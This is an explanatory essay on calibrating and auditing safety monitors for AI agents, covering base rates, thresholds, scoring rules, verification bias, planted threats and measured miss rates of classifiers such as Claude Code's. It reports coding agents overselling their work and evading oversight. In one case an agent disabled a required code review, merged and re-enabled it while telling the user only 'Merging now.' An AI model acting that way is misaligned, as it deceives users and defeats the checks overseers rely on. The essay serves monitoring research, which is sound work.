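| 90% | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 99% | 50% | 0.98% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 9.1% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 50% |

The correction leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. After Platt scaling, it means adding 9.21 to B. But it greatly magnifies small errors near the top of the scale. Scores of 99% and 99.9%, which look almost the same on the fitting data, become 1% and 9%. To tell those two scores apart, developers must know whether one in 100 or one in 1,000 of the cases at that level is harmless, which takes thousands of examples.

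Often nobody knows the base rate in real use. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker's *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* proposes estimating it from the classifier's scores. The method starts with a guess, uses it to correct every score, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate settles. They tested this with a neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When one class made up 10% of the new cases, the method's estimate averaged 14.7%. Correcting the scores with that estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% when they used the true share.

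An older method works backwards from the share of cases flagged:

base rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

This calculation is unreliable when threats are very rare. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of threats, one case in 10,000 is a threat, and developers believe the false alarm rate is 0.40% when it is really 0.41%. They would estimate a base rate of 0.021%, more than double the true rate of 0.01%. Saerens and colleagues' method also depends on accurate scores, and 10% was the smallest share in that experiment. For rare threats, investigating a sample of cases is safer.

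### What breaks the correction

The correction assumes that threats and harmless cases each look the same in real use as in the fitting data, and that only their proportions may differ. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls a change in proportions alone prior probability shift and distinguishes it from other changes, such as a change in the mix of inputs.

Benchmarks often include many harmless cases that look suspicious, which breaks the assumption that their harmless cases score like ordinary ones. When half the benchmark cases are threats, a score of 90% means that such scores are nine times as common among threats as among harmless cases. If ordinary harmless actions received that score only a tenth as often as the benchmark's harmless cases, the ratio would be 90. With one threat per 10,000 actions, the true probability of a threat would then be 0.9% instead of 0.09%.

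Staged threats can cause the opposite error. If real attackers hid their work better than the staged ones, so that their actions got that score a third as often, the true probability would be 0.03%. More of their actions would get low scores, which would then understate the danger. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* found significant miscalibration when attackers used jailbreaks, which change what a harmful request looks like.

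Harmless activity can also change after fitting, as it did when coding agents began to set off rules written for human attackers. Changing the definition of the event breaks the correction too, because the old labels no longer apply. Developers can avoid part of the problem by taking harmless cases from real use, even if they have to stage most of the threats.

### Set the threshold

Operators can now compare the corrected probability with the threshold from the cost rule. That threshold was about 0.01% for a review cost of 10 and a miss cost of 100,000. If one case in 10,000 is a threat, a corrected probability of 0.01% corresponds to an uncorrected score of 50%.

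They should also test how many harmless cases exceed the threshold. Suppose they set it at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. The chance that more than a share α of future harmless cases will exceed it is (1 − α)^m. To keep that chance at 5% or less, they need

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

Limiting the false alarm rate to 5% requires 59 independent harmless cases, a 1% limit requires 299, and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. Ten attempts at the same task do not count as ten independent cases. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to guarantee even a 10% limit, so Gao's procedure set no threshold.

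The guarantee also fails if future cases differ from the sample. Gao tested monitors that read a language model's internal activity to predict whether an agent would obey instructions planted by an attacker. Thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. One monitor ranked individual attempts well, with a 0.92 chance of scoring an unsafe attempt above a safe one. Yet at the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao considers 38 cases too few for a firm conclusion, but the result shows that good overall ranking does not guarantee a usable threshold.

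### Claude Code's two-stage classifier

Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code uses two levels of caution. File reads and searches never reach it because they cannot change anything. Edits inside the user's project also skip it because the user can review and undo them.

For the remaining actions, a fast filter instructed to "err on the side of blocking" outputs only yes or no. If it flags an action, the classifier processes the same material again, but the final instruction is now to reason carefully. The table gives Anthropic's reported results.

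| | Fast filter alone | With reasoning stage |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic data thefts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but the miss rate on real cases rose from 6.6% to 17%. If scores followed bell curves, raising the fast filter's threshold enough to cut its false alarm rate to 0.4% would have raised the miss rate to about 41%. Reasoning therefore seems to make the classifier better at telling real cases from false ones, as well as less strict. The miss rates are rough estimates because there were only 52 real cases.

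In the million-action example, the reasoning stage would prevent about 81,000 false blocks and let through about ten more dangerous actions. Adding the stage is worthwhile if a missed dangerous action does less harm than about 7,800 false blocks. If the harm is set at 10 for a false block and 100,000 for a miss, a miss is as bad as 10,000 false blocks, so the fast filter would do slightly better on its own.

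The case for a low threshold is stronger in Claude Code, where a false alarm usually leads only to a retry. If a retry has a cost of 0.1 instead of 10, the cost rule lowers the threshold from one in 10,000 to one in a million. If each false alarm ended a session, at a cost of 100, the threshold would rise to about one in 1,000.

But retries cause little trouble only while they are rare. With the fast filter alone, an agent taking 200 harmless actions would face 17 false blocks on average. If the errors were independent, about a quarter of such sessions would reach the limit of 20 blocks, at which Claude Code involves a person, or stops if there is no one to ask. Adding the reasoning stage reduces the average to less than one false block per session.

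Exempting safe actions helps too, because it raises the base rate among the rest. If the exemptions removed 80% of a million actions and none of the 100 dangerous ones, one in 2,000 of the remaining actions would be dangerous. If the error rates stayed the same, precision would rise from 2% to about 9%. The false alarm rate would probably rise somewhat, though, because the exemptions would remove the actions that are easiest to classify.

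Anthropic later improved the classifier by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate on attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did not give a new false alarm rate, so some of the improvement may have come from a stricter threshold.

The classifier outputs a decision, not a probability, so nobody can check its calibration directly. The wording of the instruction determines how readily it flags an input, as a threshold would. Developers who want finer control could use the probability the model assigns to the word "yes" as a score, and calibrate that.

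### Match the response to probability and severity

A monitor usually needs more than one threshold, because operators can respond in several ways. The next table applies the cost rule to three responses, using invented costs. The harm is the loss that the response would prevent.

| Response | Cost if unnecessary | Worthwhile above, for a harm of 100 | Worthwhile above, for a harm of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
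| Block the action and let the agent retry | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Ask a person to review it | 10 | 9% | 0.01% |
| Suspend the agent | 1,000 | 91% | 1% |

A stronger response is justified only if it would prevent harm that a weaker one would not. If blocking a deletion already saves the data, the only reason to suspend the agent is the harm it might do next.

Claude Code also has responses that are milder or stricter than a block followed by a retry. When a web page seems to contain planted instructions, the agent receives a warning along with the page. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Users who want to do that have to leave automatic mode or run the command themselves.

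Monitors should report probability and severity separately. A 0.1% chance of losing 100,000 and a certain loss of 100 have the same expected loss, but labeling both "high risk" would mislead readers about at least one of them. When Anthropic graded past sessions, it used a severity scale from 0, for a reversible action on local files, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7. It rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action on a separate scale.

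### Scoring rules that make exaggeration costly

Developers who train a monitor, or choose between several, can use a proper scoring rule so that exaggerating a threat does not improve a monitor's expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call such a rule strictly proper if only the forecast that the forecaster believes gets the best expected score.

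The Brier score is a common way to score probability estimates. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a threat and 0 for a harmless case, so lower scores are better. If one case in ten is a threat, a calibrated monitor that gives each case 10% scores 0.09, while an inflated one that gives each case 40% scores 0.18.

| | Penalty on the threat | Penalty on nine harmless cases | Average |
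|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (10%) | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Inflated (40%) | 0.36 | 1.44 | 0.18 |

The inflated monitor does better on the threat but loses three times as much as it gains on the harmless cases. More generally, if the true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The monitor's forecast does not affect the first term. The second is zero when the monitor reports its actual estimate, and it grows with the square of any exaggeration or understatement. A scheme that rewards detected threats but does not penalize false alarms has no such term, so a monitor can increase its reward by raising its forecasts.

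A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to exaggerate only if the monitor isn't rewarded for exaggerating in some other way. If developers also reward the monitor when reviewers read its reports, and reviewers read only reports with a threat probability above 50%, the monitor again has an incentive to exaggerate. Scoring also requires a known outcome, and it is often unknown whether someone had hostile intent.

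Good calibration is not sufficient either. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a forecaster that always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. A monitor that gave every action a 0.01% probability of being dangerous would not help find the 100 dangerous ones. The Brier score rewards monitors that separate threats from harmless cases, but the reward is small when threats are very rare. The next table shows the total Brier and logarithmic penalties over a million cases with 100 threats, if a monitor gives every case the same probability. The logarithmic score is another strictly proper rule, whose penalty is −ln(p) for a threat and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless case.

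| Stated probability | Total Brier penalty | Total logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100.00 | Infinite |
| 0.001% | 100.00 | 1,161 |
| 0.01% (correct) | 99.99 | 1,021 |
| 0.1% | 100.80 | 1,691 |
| 1% | 198.00 | 10,510 |

Overstating a threat's probability tenfold raises the Brier penalty by less than 1% and the logarithmic penalty by 66%. The Brier penalty is also nearly the same for the correct forecast as for one that rules out threats altogether. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) note in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that when an event's probability is below one half, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score on average than any forecast above twice the true probability.

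Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers this a reason to abandon the score. If an event happens one time in ten, the Brier score prefers a forecast of 0% to one of 25%, even though the 0% forecast is wrong every time the event happens. Serafini and colleagues think the choice of score should depend on the task, and that the logarithmic score may suit alarm systems in which overconfidence could put lives at risk. However, a few cases can dominate the total logarithmic score, since a single threat given a probability of zero makes the penalty infinite.

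No scoring rule can make up for a lack of events. Serafini and colleagues compared forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033% over 10,000 cases. With their method, the higher forecast gets the better Brier score only if more than 12 events occur. If the true rate were 0.1%, we would expect about ten events, with only about a one in five chance of more than 12. Developers can compare monitors more clearly by scoring them on data with many added threats and then correcting for the base rate, but the result depends on those threats being realistic.

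### Language models' suspicion scores

Many language-model monitors output a suspicion score, such as 80 out of 100. Most research on whether models' stated probabilities are accurate concerns their confidence in their own answers, not their estimates of how dangerous someone else's actions are. Its results vary greatly between models.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. The models scored between 0.103 and 0.367, and five did worse than the guesser. A person who answered the same questions with internet access scored 0.105.

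Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation. Reasoning also helped, up to a point. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 with low effort to 0.117 with standard effort, but was about the same with high effort (0.121). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst performer, was severely overconfident on some kinds of question, while Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds. Stronger models have appeared since. The Brier score also partly reflects how many answers were right, not only calibration.

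Operators often choose small models to make monitoring cheap, but *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Fitting a calibration curve to these scores cannot fix this, because cases with the same score receive the same probability. The model's next-word probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better, so a developer with access to them can use them as the score.

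Developers can also change the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found an internal signal of how likely an answer was to be correct. Adjusting the model's internal activity to make its stated confidence match this signal greatly improved calibration. The paper also cites earlier work that fine-tuned models with proper scoring rules. Both approaches require more access than a company usually has when it rents a model.

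Simpler corrections worked for the nine guard models in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. One was temperature scaling, which for a yes-or-no verdict divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant. Dividing by 2 turns a probability of 95% into 81%. When developers have no labelled cases for fitting the constant, they can use contextual calibration, which measures the model's leaning towards one verdict on an input without content and removes it.

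Some developers try to improve a monitor's scores through its instructions. A monitoring prompt in *Back to Basics* (2026) calls for scores that are "not paranoid in either direction" and warns against giving everything a moderate score. It also tells the model that auditors will examine only the top 1% of scores. Choosing that 1% requires a good ranking, which a model can provide without calibrated probabilities. If threats are very rare, calibrated probabilities would be close to zero for almost every case, so a prompt that calls for both calibration and ranking should specify whether the scores are meant as probabilities or only as a way to rank cases.

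Stating the base rate in the prompt may not help much. When Hida and colleagues told language models what share of studies was relevant, the information had little influence on the models' choices. Developers can instead fit the monitor's suspicion scores to labelled cases and correct for the base rate themselves. They would have to repeat the fitting for each new model, because Yang and colleagues found that different language-model monitors can give highly inconsistent results. They should also repeat it after changing the instructions, since asking for quoted evidence increased most models' false alarms in *AutoMonitor-Bench*.

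## How can that calibration be checked in use?

Scores that were accurate when developers fitted them can become wrong in use. Checking them requires finding out what really happened in a sample of cases. Operators who investigate only the cases the monitor flagged can estimate its precision, but they learn nothing about the threats it missed.

### Verification bias

If reviewers in the million-action example read all 4,090 flags, they would find the 90 dangerous actions among them and correctly calculate precision as 2.2%. They would not find the ten missed actions, which are among the 995,910 that nobody read, and they would get the same result if there had been 10,000 of them.

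Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Doctors then take a biopsy from most people with an abnormal scan but few with a normal one, and the biopsy settles whether they have cancer.

| | Biopsy finds cancer | Biopsy finds none | No biopsy | Total |
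|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Normal scan | 5 | 35 | 360 | 400 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%, and its false alarm rate was 42%. Verification bias inflated both rates, because doctors biopsied 75% of people with abnormal scans but only 10% of those with normal ones. If the people who weren't biopsied resemble those who were and had the same scan result, there are about 67 cancers among people with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal ones. The scan then detects only 57% of cancers, and its false alarm rate is 9%.

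The mistake is common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

A monitor can also look more accurate than it is if flagged cases get a better check than unflagged ones, a problem *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes in diagnostic tests. OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with employees' own reports has this weakness.

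The 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's classifier, on 52 real overeager actions, may also be too low. Anthropic collected those actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or it was flagged later. The sample therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest for a classifier to catch.

### A stratified audit

Auditors can address this by also reviewing some unflagged cases. A simple random sample would contain almost only obviously harmless cases, so they can divide the traffic into groups, sample each group at a different rate and then weight the results. In this invented example, a company audits 100,000 agent sessions.

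| Group | Sessions | Reviewed | Threats found | Each review stands for | Estimated threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 500 | 60 | 2 sessions | 120 |
| Just below the threshold | 4,000 | 800 | 8 | 5 sessions | 40 |
| All others | 95,000 | 1,900 | 1 | 50 sessions | 50 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,200 | 69 | | 210 |

The monitor's precision is 12% (60 of 500). It missed an estimated 90 of 210 threats (43%), and its false alarm rate is about 0.9%. Without the weights, the auditors would have counted nine misses among 69 threats and put the miss rate at 13%.

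The group just below the threshold shows what a slightly lower threshold would catch. In the example, flagging all 4,000 of those sessions would find about 40 more threats, or one for every 100 extra flags. The operator can weigh those 100 flags against the harm of missing one threat.

The estimate is sensitive to the single threat found in the last group, which counts as 50. If the auditors had found none there, the estimated miss rate would be 25%, and if they had found two, it would be 54%. One threat in 1,900 reviews is consistent with anything from one to about 280 threats in the whole group, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 73%, even if the other two estimates are exactly right. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in their example, where changing one patient's biopsy result moved the estimated detection rate from 77% to 87%. They concluded that the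 standard corrections are inadequate when there are few known misses.

A monitor that is confidently wrong gives a threat a low score, so the score is a poor guide to where such threats are. Reviewing more low-scoring sessions would help find them, as would dividing those sessions by something other than the score, such as whether the agent had access to a live database.

### How many cases to review

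If an audit of n random unflagged cases finds no threats, the formula for setting a threshold from harmless cases gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the rate of threats among all unflagged cases, with 95% confidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial.

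| Random unflagged cases reviewed, no threats found | Highest plausible rate | Threats that could remain per million unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 reviews, or 1,000 hours of work at two minutes each. Even then, the monitor in the million-action example could have a miss rate as high as 53%, because it caught 90 dangerous actions and as many as 100 could remain among the unflagged ones. For very rare threats, random review can put an upper bound on total undetected harm but usually can't establish that the miss rate is low.

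The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every threat they see. If they recognised only half, the limit would double to 6/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes a similar point about medicine: a report of "no serious adverse effects" means little unless readers know how thoroughly the researchers looked. The rule also requires independent cases, and 30,000 actions from 100 long sessions are not independent of each other.

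Known threats give a more direct estimate of the miss rate, but it needs an interval. For an observed share p in n cases, a common choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Anthropic's 17% corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases, which gives an interval of 9% to 30%. The classifier might miss one overeager action in eleven or nearly one in three. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take around 220 cases. The 5.7% miss rate on 1,000 synthetic data thefts has a much narrower interval, 4.4% to 7.3%, but it describes thefts that Anthropic generated for the test. More synthetic cases would not make it a better estimate of how often the classifier misses real ones.

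### Whether "harmless" traffic was harmless

Calculating a false alarm rate requires knowing which cases were harmless. Anthropic does not say whether anyone labelled the 10,000 real actions behind its 0.4% rate.

If Anthropic presumed that the flagged actions were all harmless, some of the 40 or so flags may have been correct. If ten were, the false alarm rate would drop only from 0.4% to 0.3%, but precision on that traffic would rise from zero to 25%. Reading 40 flags takes an afternoon, so operators have little reason not to check.

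The opposite presumption, that every flag is a threat until somebody disproves it, is just as risky because the operator's reported threat rate will then include the monitor's mistakes.

### Tests for inflation itself

An audit shows how often a monitor is wrong, and operators can add tests that show whether it exaggerates. The simplest test is to run the monitor on traffic that people know is harmless, such as routine tasks that staff carried out with an agent and then checked. Every threat the monitor reports in that traffic is false, whatever the base rate elsewhere. The audit should include the monitor's scores and wording as well as its flags. If the monitor gives these harmless actions an average 5% probability of being dangerous, when only one ordinary action in 10,000 is, its scores are far too high even if few cross the threshold.

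Matched pairs, like those in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, show whether a monitor reacts to a topic or to misconduct. For example, an auditor might pair an agent that deletes a folder at the user's request with one that deletes the same folder after the user forbade it. A monitor that gives both the same score hasn't taken permission into account.

Auditors can also take a set of harmless cases, say 200, and present each one in two wordings, such as "the agent removed three temporary files" and "the agent wiped three temporary files". The facts are identical, so a higher score for the second wording comes from tone. Adding a claim, such as another monitor's suspicion, would be a different test, because a claim can be real evidence.

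| | Flagged with suspicious wording | Not flagged with suspicious wording |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged with neutral wording | 6 | 4 |
| Not flagged with neutral wording | 18 | 172 |

The suspicious wording raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 12%. Only the 22 cases where the verdict changed help show whether this increase is due to chance. If wording made no difference, about half of them should have changed in each direction, and a split as uneven as 18 to 4 would happen by chance about once in 230 tests. Because each case is judged under both wordings, 200 cases are enough to detect an effect that two separate samples of that size could easily miss.

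The people who decide what really happened can exaggerate threats too. A reviewer who knows that a monitor flagged a session may look harder for something wrong, or may dismiss the flag after a long run of false alarms. A blind review reduces this bias by mixing flagged and unflagged cases and removing the monitor's score and explanation. Two people then judge each case separately, which also shows how often reasonable reviewers disagree. Auditors should keep the mix of cases steady between audits, because the experiments with dots and faces showed that people's standards can shift when threats become rarer.

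### Planted threats

Real threats may be too rare for auditors to measure a monitor's miss rate, so auditors can plant artificial ones. Airports have long done this with baggage screeners. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener spots it, and screeners get feedback that they would almost never get from real threats. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who catch too few of these planted threats to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

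At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the planted images. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of those images for realism. About 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray and 8% of those with a bag. If screeners learn to spot the flaws, they would find less than 88% of real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the method works because screeners considered two-thirds of the images realistic.

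An auditor can test an AI monitor in the same way by inserting staged misconduct into copies of real agent transcripts, where it can't do any damage. If the monitor catches 270 of 300 planted threats, its detection rate on threats of that kind is 90%, with an interval of 86% to 93%. Auditors should also plant harmless material made with the same tools, because a monitor that has only learned to recognise edited transcripts will flag that too.

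Planting threats makes them look more common than they are. Adding those 300 threats to the million-action example would raise the base rate from 0.01% to 0.04% and the apparent precision from 2.2% to 8.3%, even though the real flags hadn't changed. An operator that fitted scores to this mixture would overstate the probability of a real threat about fourfold. So auditors need to keep a separate record of the threats they planted and remove them before calculating precision or refitting scores. They can't remove the effect on human reviewers as easily, because people who see more threats also raise more false alarms.

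Smaller developers may not be able to stage enough threats themselves. METR (2025) released MALT, a labelled collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, because there was no public set of realistic incidents for measuring its own monitors' accuracy.

### A study of 8,600 coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026), by the research lab Transluce, shows how a careful team checks a monitor and which figures it can still leave out. Transluce had a language model read about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from the lab itself. The model looked for overselling, which means leading the user to believe that work is more complete or better tested than it is, and for monitor evasion, which here means weakening a review or test without the user's permission.

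The researchers had Claude Fable turn a short description of each behaviour into a detailed rubric, which they edited. They tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read cases the judge had called severe and compared its results with a small set they had labelled by hand. Then they gave every severe case to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote the strongest argument that the behaviour was absent before deciding whether the judge's verdict should stand. They read the disagreements and revised the rubrics again. Claude Opus 5 was the final judge.

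A case counted as severe if it had serious consequences or was flagrant. In one example, an agent found that a project required a reviewer's approval before new code could go live. It switched off the requirement, merged its code and switched the requirement back on, telling the user only "Merging now."

| | Monitor evasion: all flags | Monitor evasion: severe | Overselling: all flags | Overselling: severe |
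|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat sessions | 14.7% | 1.9% | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own sessions | 0.7% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The study's headline figure of about 2% of sessions for each behaviour applies only to the public sessions. Across both sources, the rate of severe cases is about 1.1% for each behaviour. One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases, almost half, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules for an agent to break. Many other sessions had no review to evade. So a company can't assume its own rate would be near 2%.

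Transluce does not report how many severe flags the second model overturned, or how often the judge agreed with the hand labels. The share overturned would show how far the first judge could be trusted alone. A final count of 95 severe cases could come from 100 severe flags or from 300. If it came from 300, the first judge would have exaggerated severity in most of them.

The second check also worked in only one direction, since it could remove a severe label but never add one. It therefore guarded against inflation but not against misses. The researchers chose this design because they particularly wanted to avoid false positives among severe cases. Under the rubric, the judge had to treat anything unknown as not severe. They also found that lies by omission were hard to catch. The severe rates may therefore be too low, though they could be too high if some users were content for the agent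 to skip a check.

"Severe" also does not mean malicious. An agent that invented a test result counted as flagrant even if there was no evidence of what it believed. Severe evasion often came from overeagerness, as when agents called it "pragmatic" to skip a check on a small change.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how many flags a second check rejected. The study searched 20,574 sessions, including many from SWE-chat, for moments when a developer had to correct an agent. GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 such episodes, then checked in a second pass whether the evidence supported each one. It kept only 16,118, or 54%.

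The episodes were rejected for errors that resemble threat inflation. In about 36% of them, the first pass flagged the agent for omitting something it might have done outside the log. In another 20%, it flagged a misunderstanding of the developer, although the developer had not corrected the agent, and in 15% it flagged unrequested work that had drawn no complaint. The first pass had treated missing evidence as a sign of fault, or judged the agent by its own standard of conduct instead of the developer's.

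Two people then read 200 of the surviving episodes and judged 93% of them genuine (interval 89% to 96%). If the second check's rejections were all correct, only about half of the original flags were genuine. The check needed its descriptions of common mistakes to catch many of the errors. When Tang and colleagues removed those descriptions in a test, it kept 74% of the episodes instead of 56%. They read 30 of the extra episodes and found that 27 were false.

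Severity was harder to judge than whether something had gone wrong. Two researchers gave the same severity rating to 71% of a sample of episodes, and the model matched their agreed rating in 64%. Most of the 16,118 episodes were ordinary problems, such as faulty code or a misread request, and only 11 involved damage that was hard to reverse. The study is therefore better evidence about how models check flags than about how dangerous agents are.

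### Stated and observed probabilities

If a monitor gives probabilities, auditors can test them with a reliability diagram. They group cases by stated probability and plot each group's average probability against the share of its cases that turned out to be threats. A calibrated monitor's points lie on the diagonal. When threats are rare, ten equal bands from 0% to 100% would put nearly every case in the first band, so each band should be wider than the one before it by a constant factor.

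| Stated probability | Cases reviewed | Threats expected | Threats found | Observed share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 0% (0–0.04%) |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 5 | 3 | 0.06% (0.02–0.18%) |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 4 | 0.4% (0.2–1.0%) |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 12 | 4% (2–7%) |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 14 | 23% (14–35%) |

The monitor clearly inflates the threats it scores at 10% or 50%, which prove real less than half as often as those scores imply. The 1% band is borderline. In the two lowest bands, 15,000 reviews were not enough to tell whether the scores are right, so publishing a diagram without intervals would make the results look far more certain than they are. Most reviews should go to the bands where a wrong probability would change the response, usually those around each threshold.

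Operators may want to replace the human reviewers with a language model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the share of cases a model judge flags is biased unless the judge is perfect, and too high when the behaviour is rare. They correct this share using the judge's error rates, as in the formula that works backwards from the share flagged, and add an interval that allows for uncertainty in those rates. In one of their examples, about 200 human-labelled cases narrow the interval to ten percentage points. That would be precise enough to measure overselling, which the judge found in a third of the public sessions, but not a threat that occurs in one session in 1,000.

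### Drift and appeals

An audit is valid only for the monitor, agents and traffic it covered. Operators can look for changes by regularly running the monitor on a fixed set of labelled cases. If its verdicts change, the monitor has changed, perhaps because a supplier updated the model. If its verdicts stay the same but it flags more live traffic, the traffic has changed, and operators can review a fresh sample to find out whether real threats or unfamiliar harmless activity caused the increase.

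A monitor's calibration also needs to be checked again when the monitored agent is replaced by a new version. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how well one model judge distinguished right from wrong answers to biology questions, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judge scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. If researchers measure a judge's error rates on one model and use them to correct its results for both, the better model can look worse. An operator that did this with two agents might retire the safer one. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model before sharing any correction between them.

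People whose work a monitor blocks know what they were trying to do, so they can report mistakes that reviewers would miss. But appeals are a biased sample. Suppose 50 of 1,000 flagged users appeal and 40 of them win. At least 40 flags were false alarms, so precision is at most 96%, but it could be far lower if most innocent users didn't appeal or didn't know they had been flagged. Some guilty users will also appeal, and nobody appeals when the monitor misses something. Operators can compare the appeals with a random sample of uncontested flags, and add successful appeals to the harmless cases they use for testing.

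### What operators should publish

Published rates are often hard to compare because they lack a denominator or a description of the sample. Most of the figures below come from audits an operator should do anyway.

| Figure | Information readers need with it |
|---|---|
| Number of flags | What counts as a threat, and whether the total refers to actions, sessions or users |
| Precision | How many flags people reviewed, how they chose them and whether they knew the monitor's verdict |
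| Miss rate | The number of known threats, the interval, and whether the threats were real, staged or planted |
| False alarm rate | Whether people checked the harmless cases or presumed them harmless |
| Stated probabilities | The observed share of threats in each band, with the number of cases |
| Flags overturned by a second check | How many real threats the check also removed |
| Appeals | How many people could appeal, how many did and how many succeeded |
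| Date of the last audit | The versions of the monitor and the agents it covered |

Operators should give counts as well as percentages, because a reader who sees only "17%" can't tell that it comes from nine cases out of 52. They may have good reason to withhold the miss rate for a particular kind of attack, since publishing it would show attackers where to try. An outside auditor could check that rate in confidence and publish only whether it met a stated limit.
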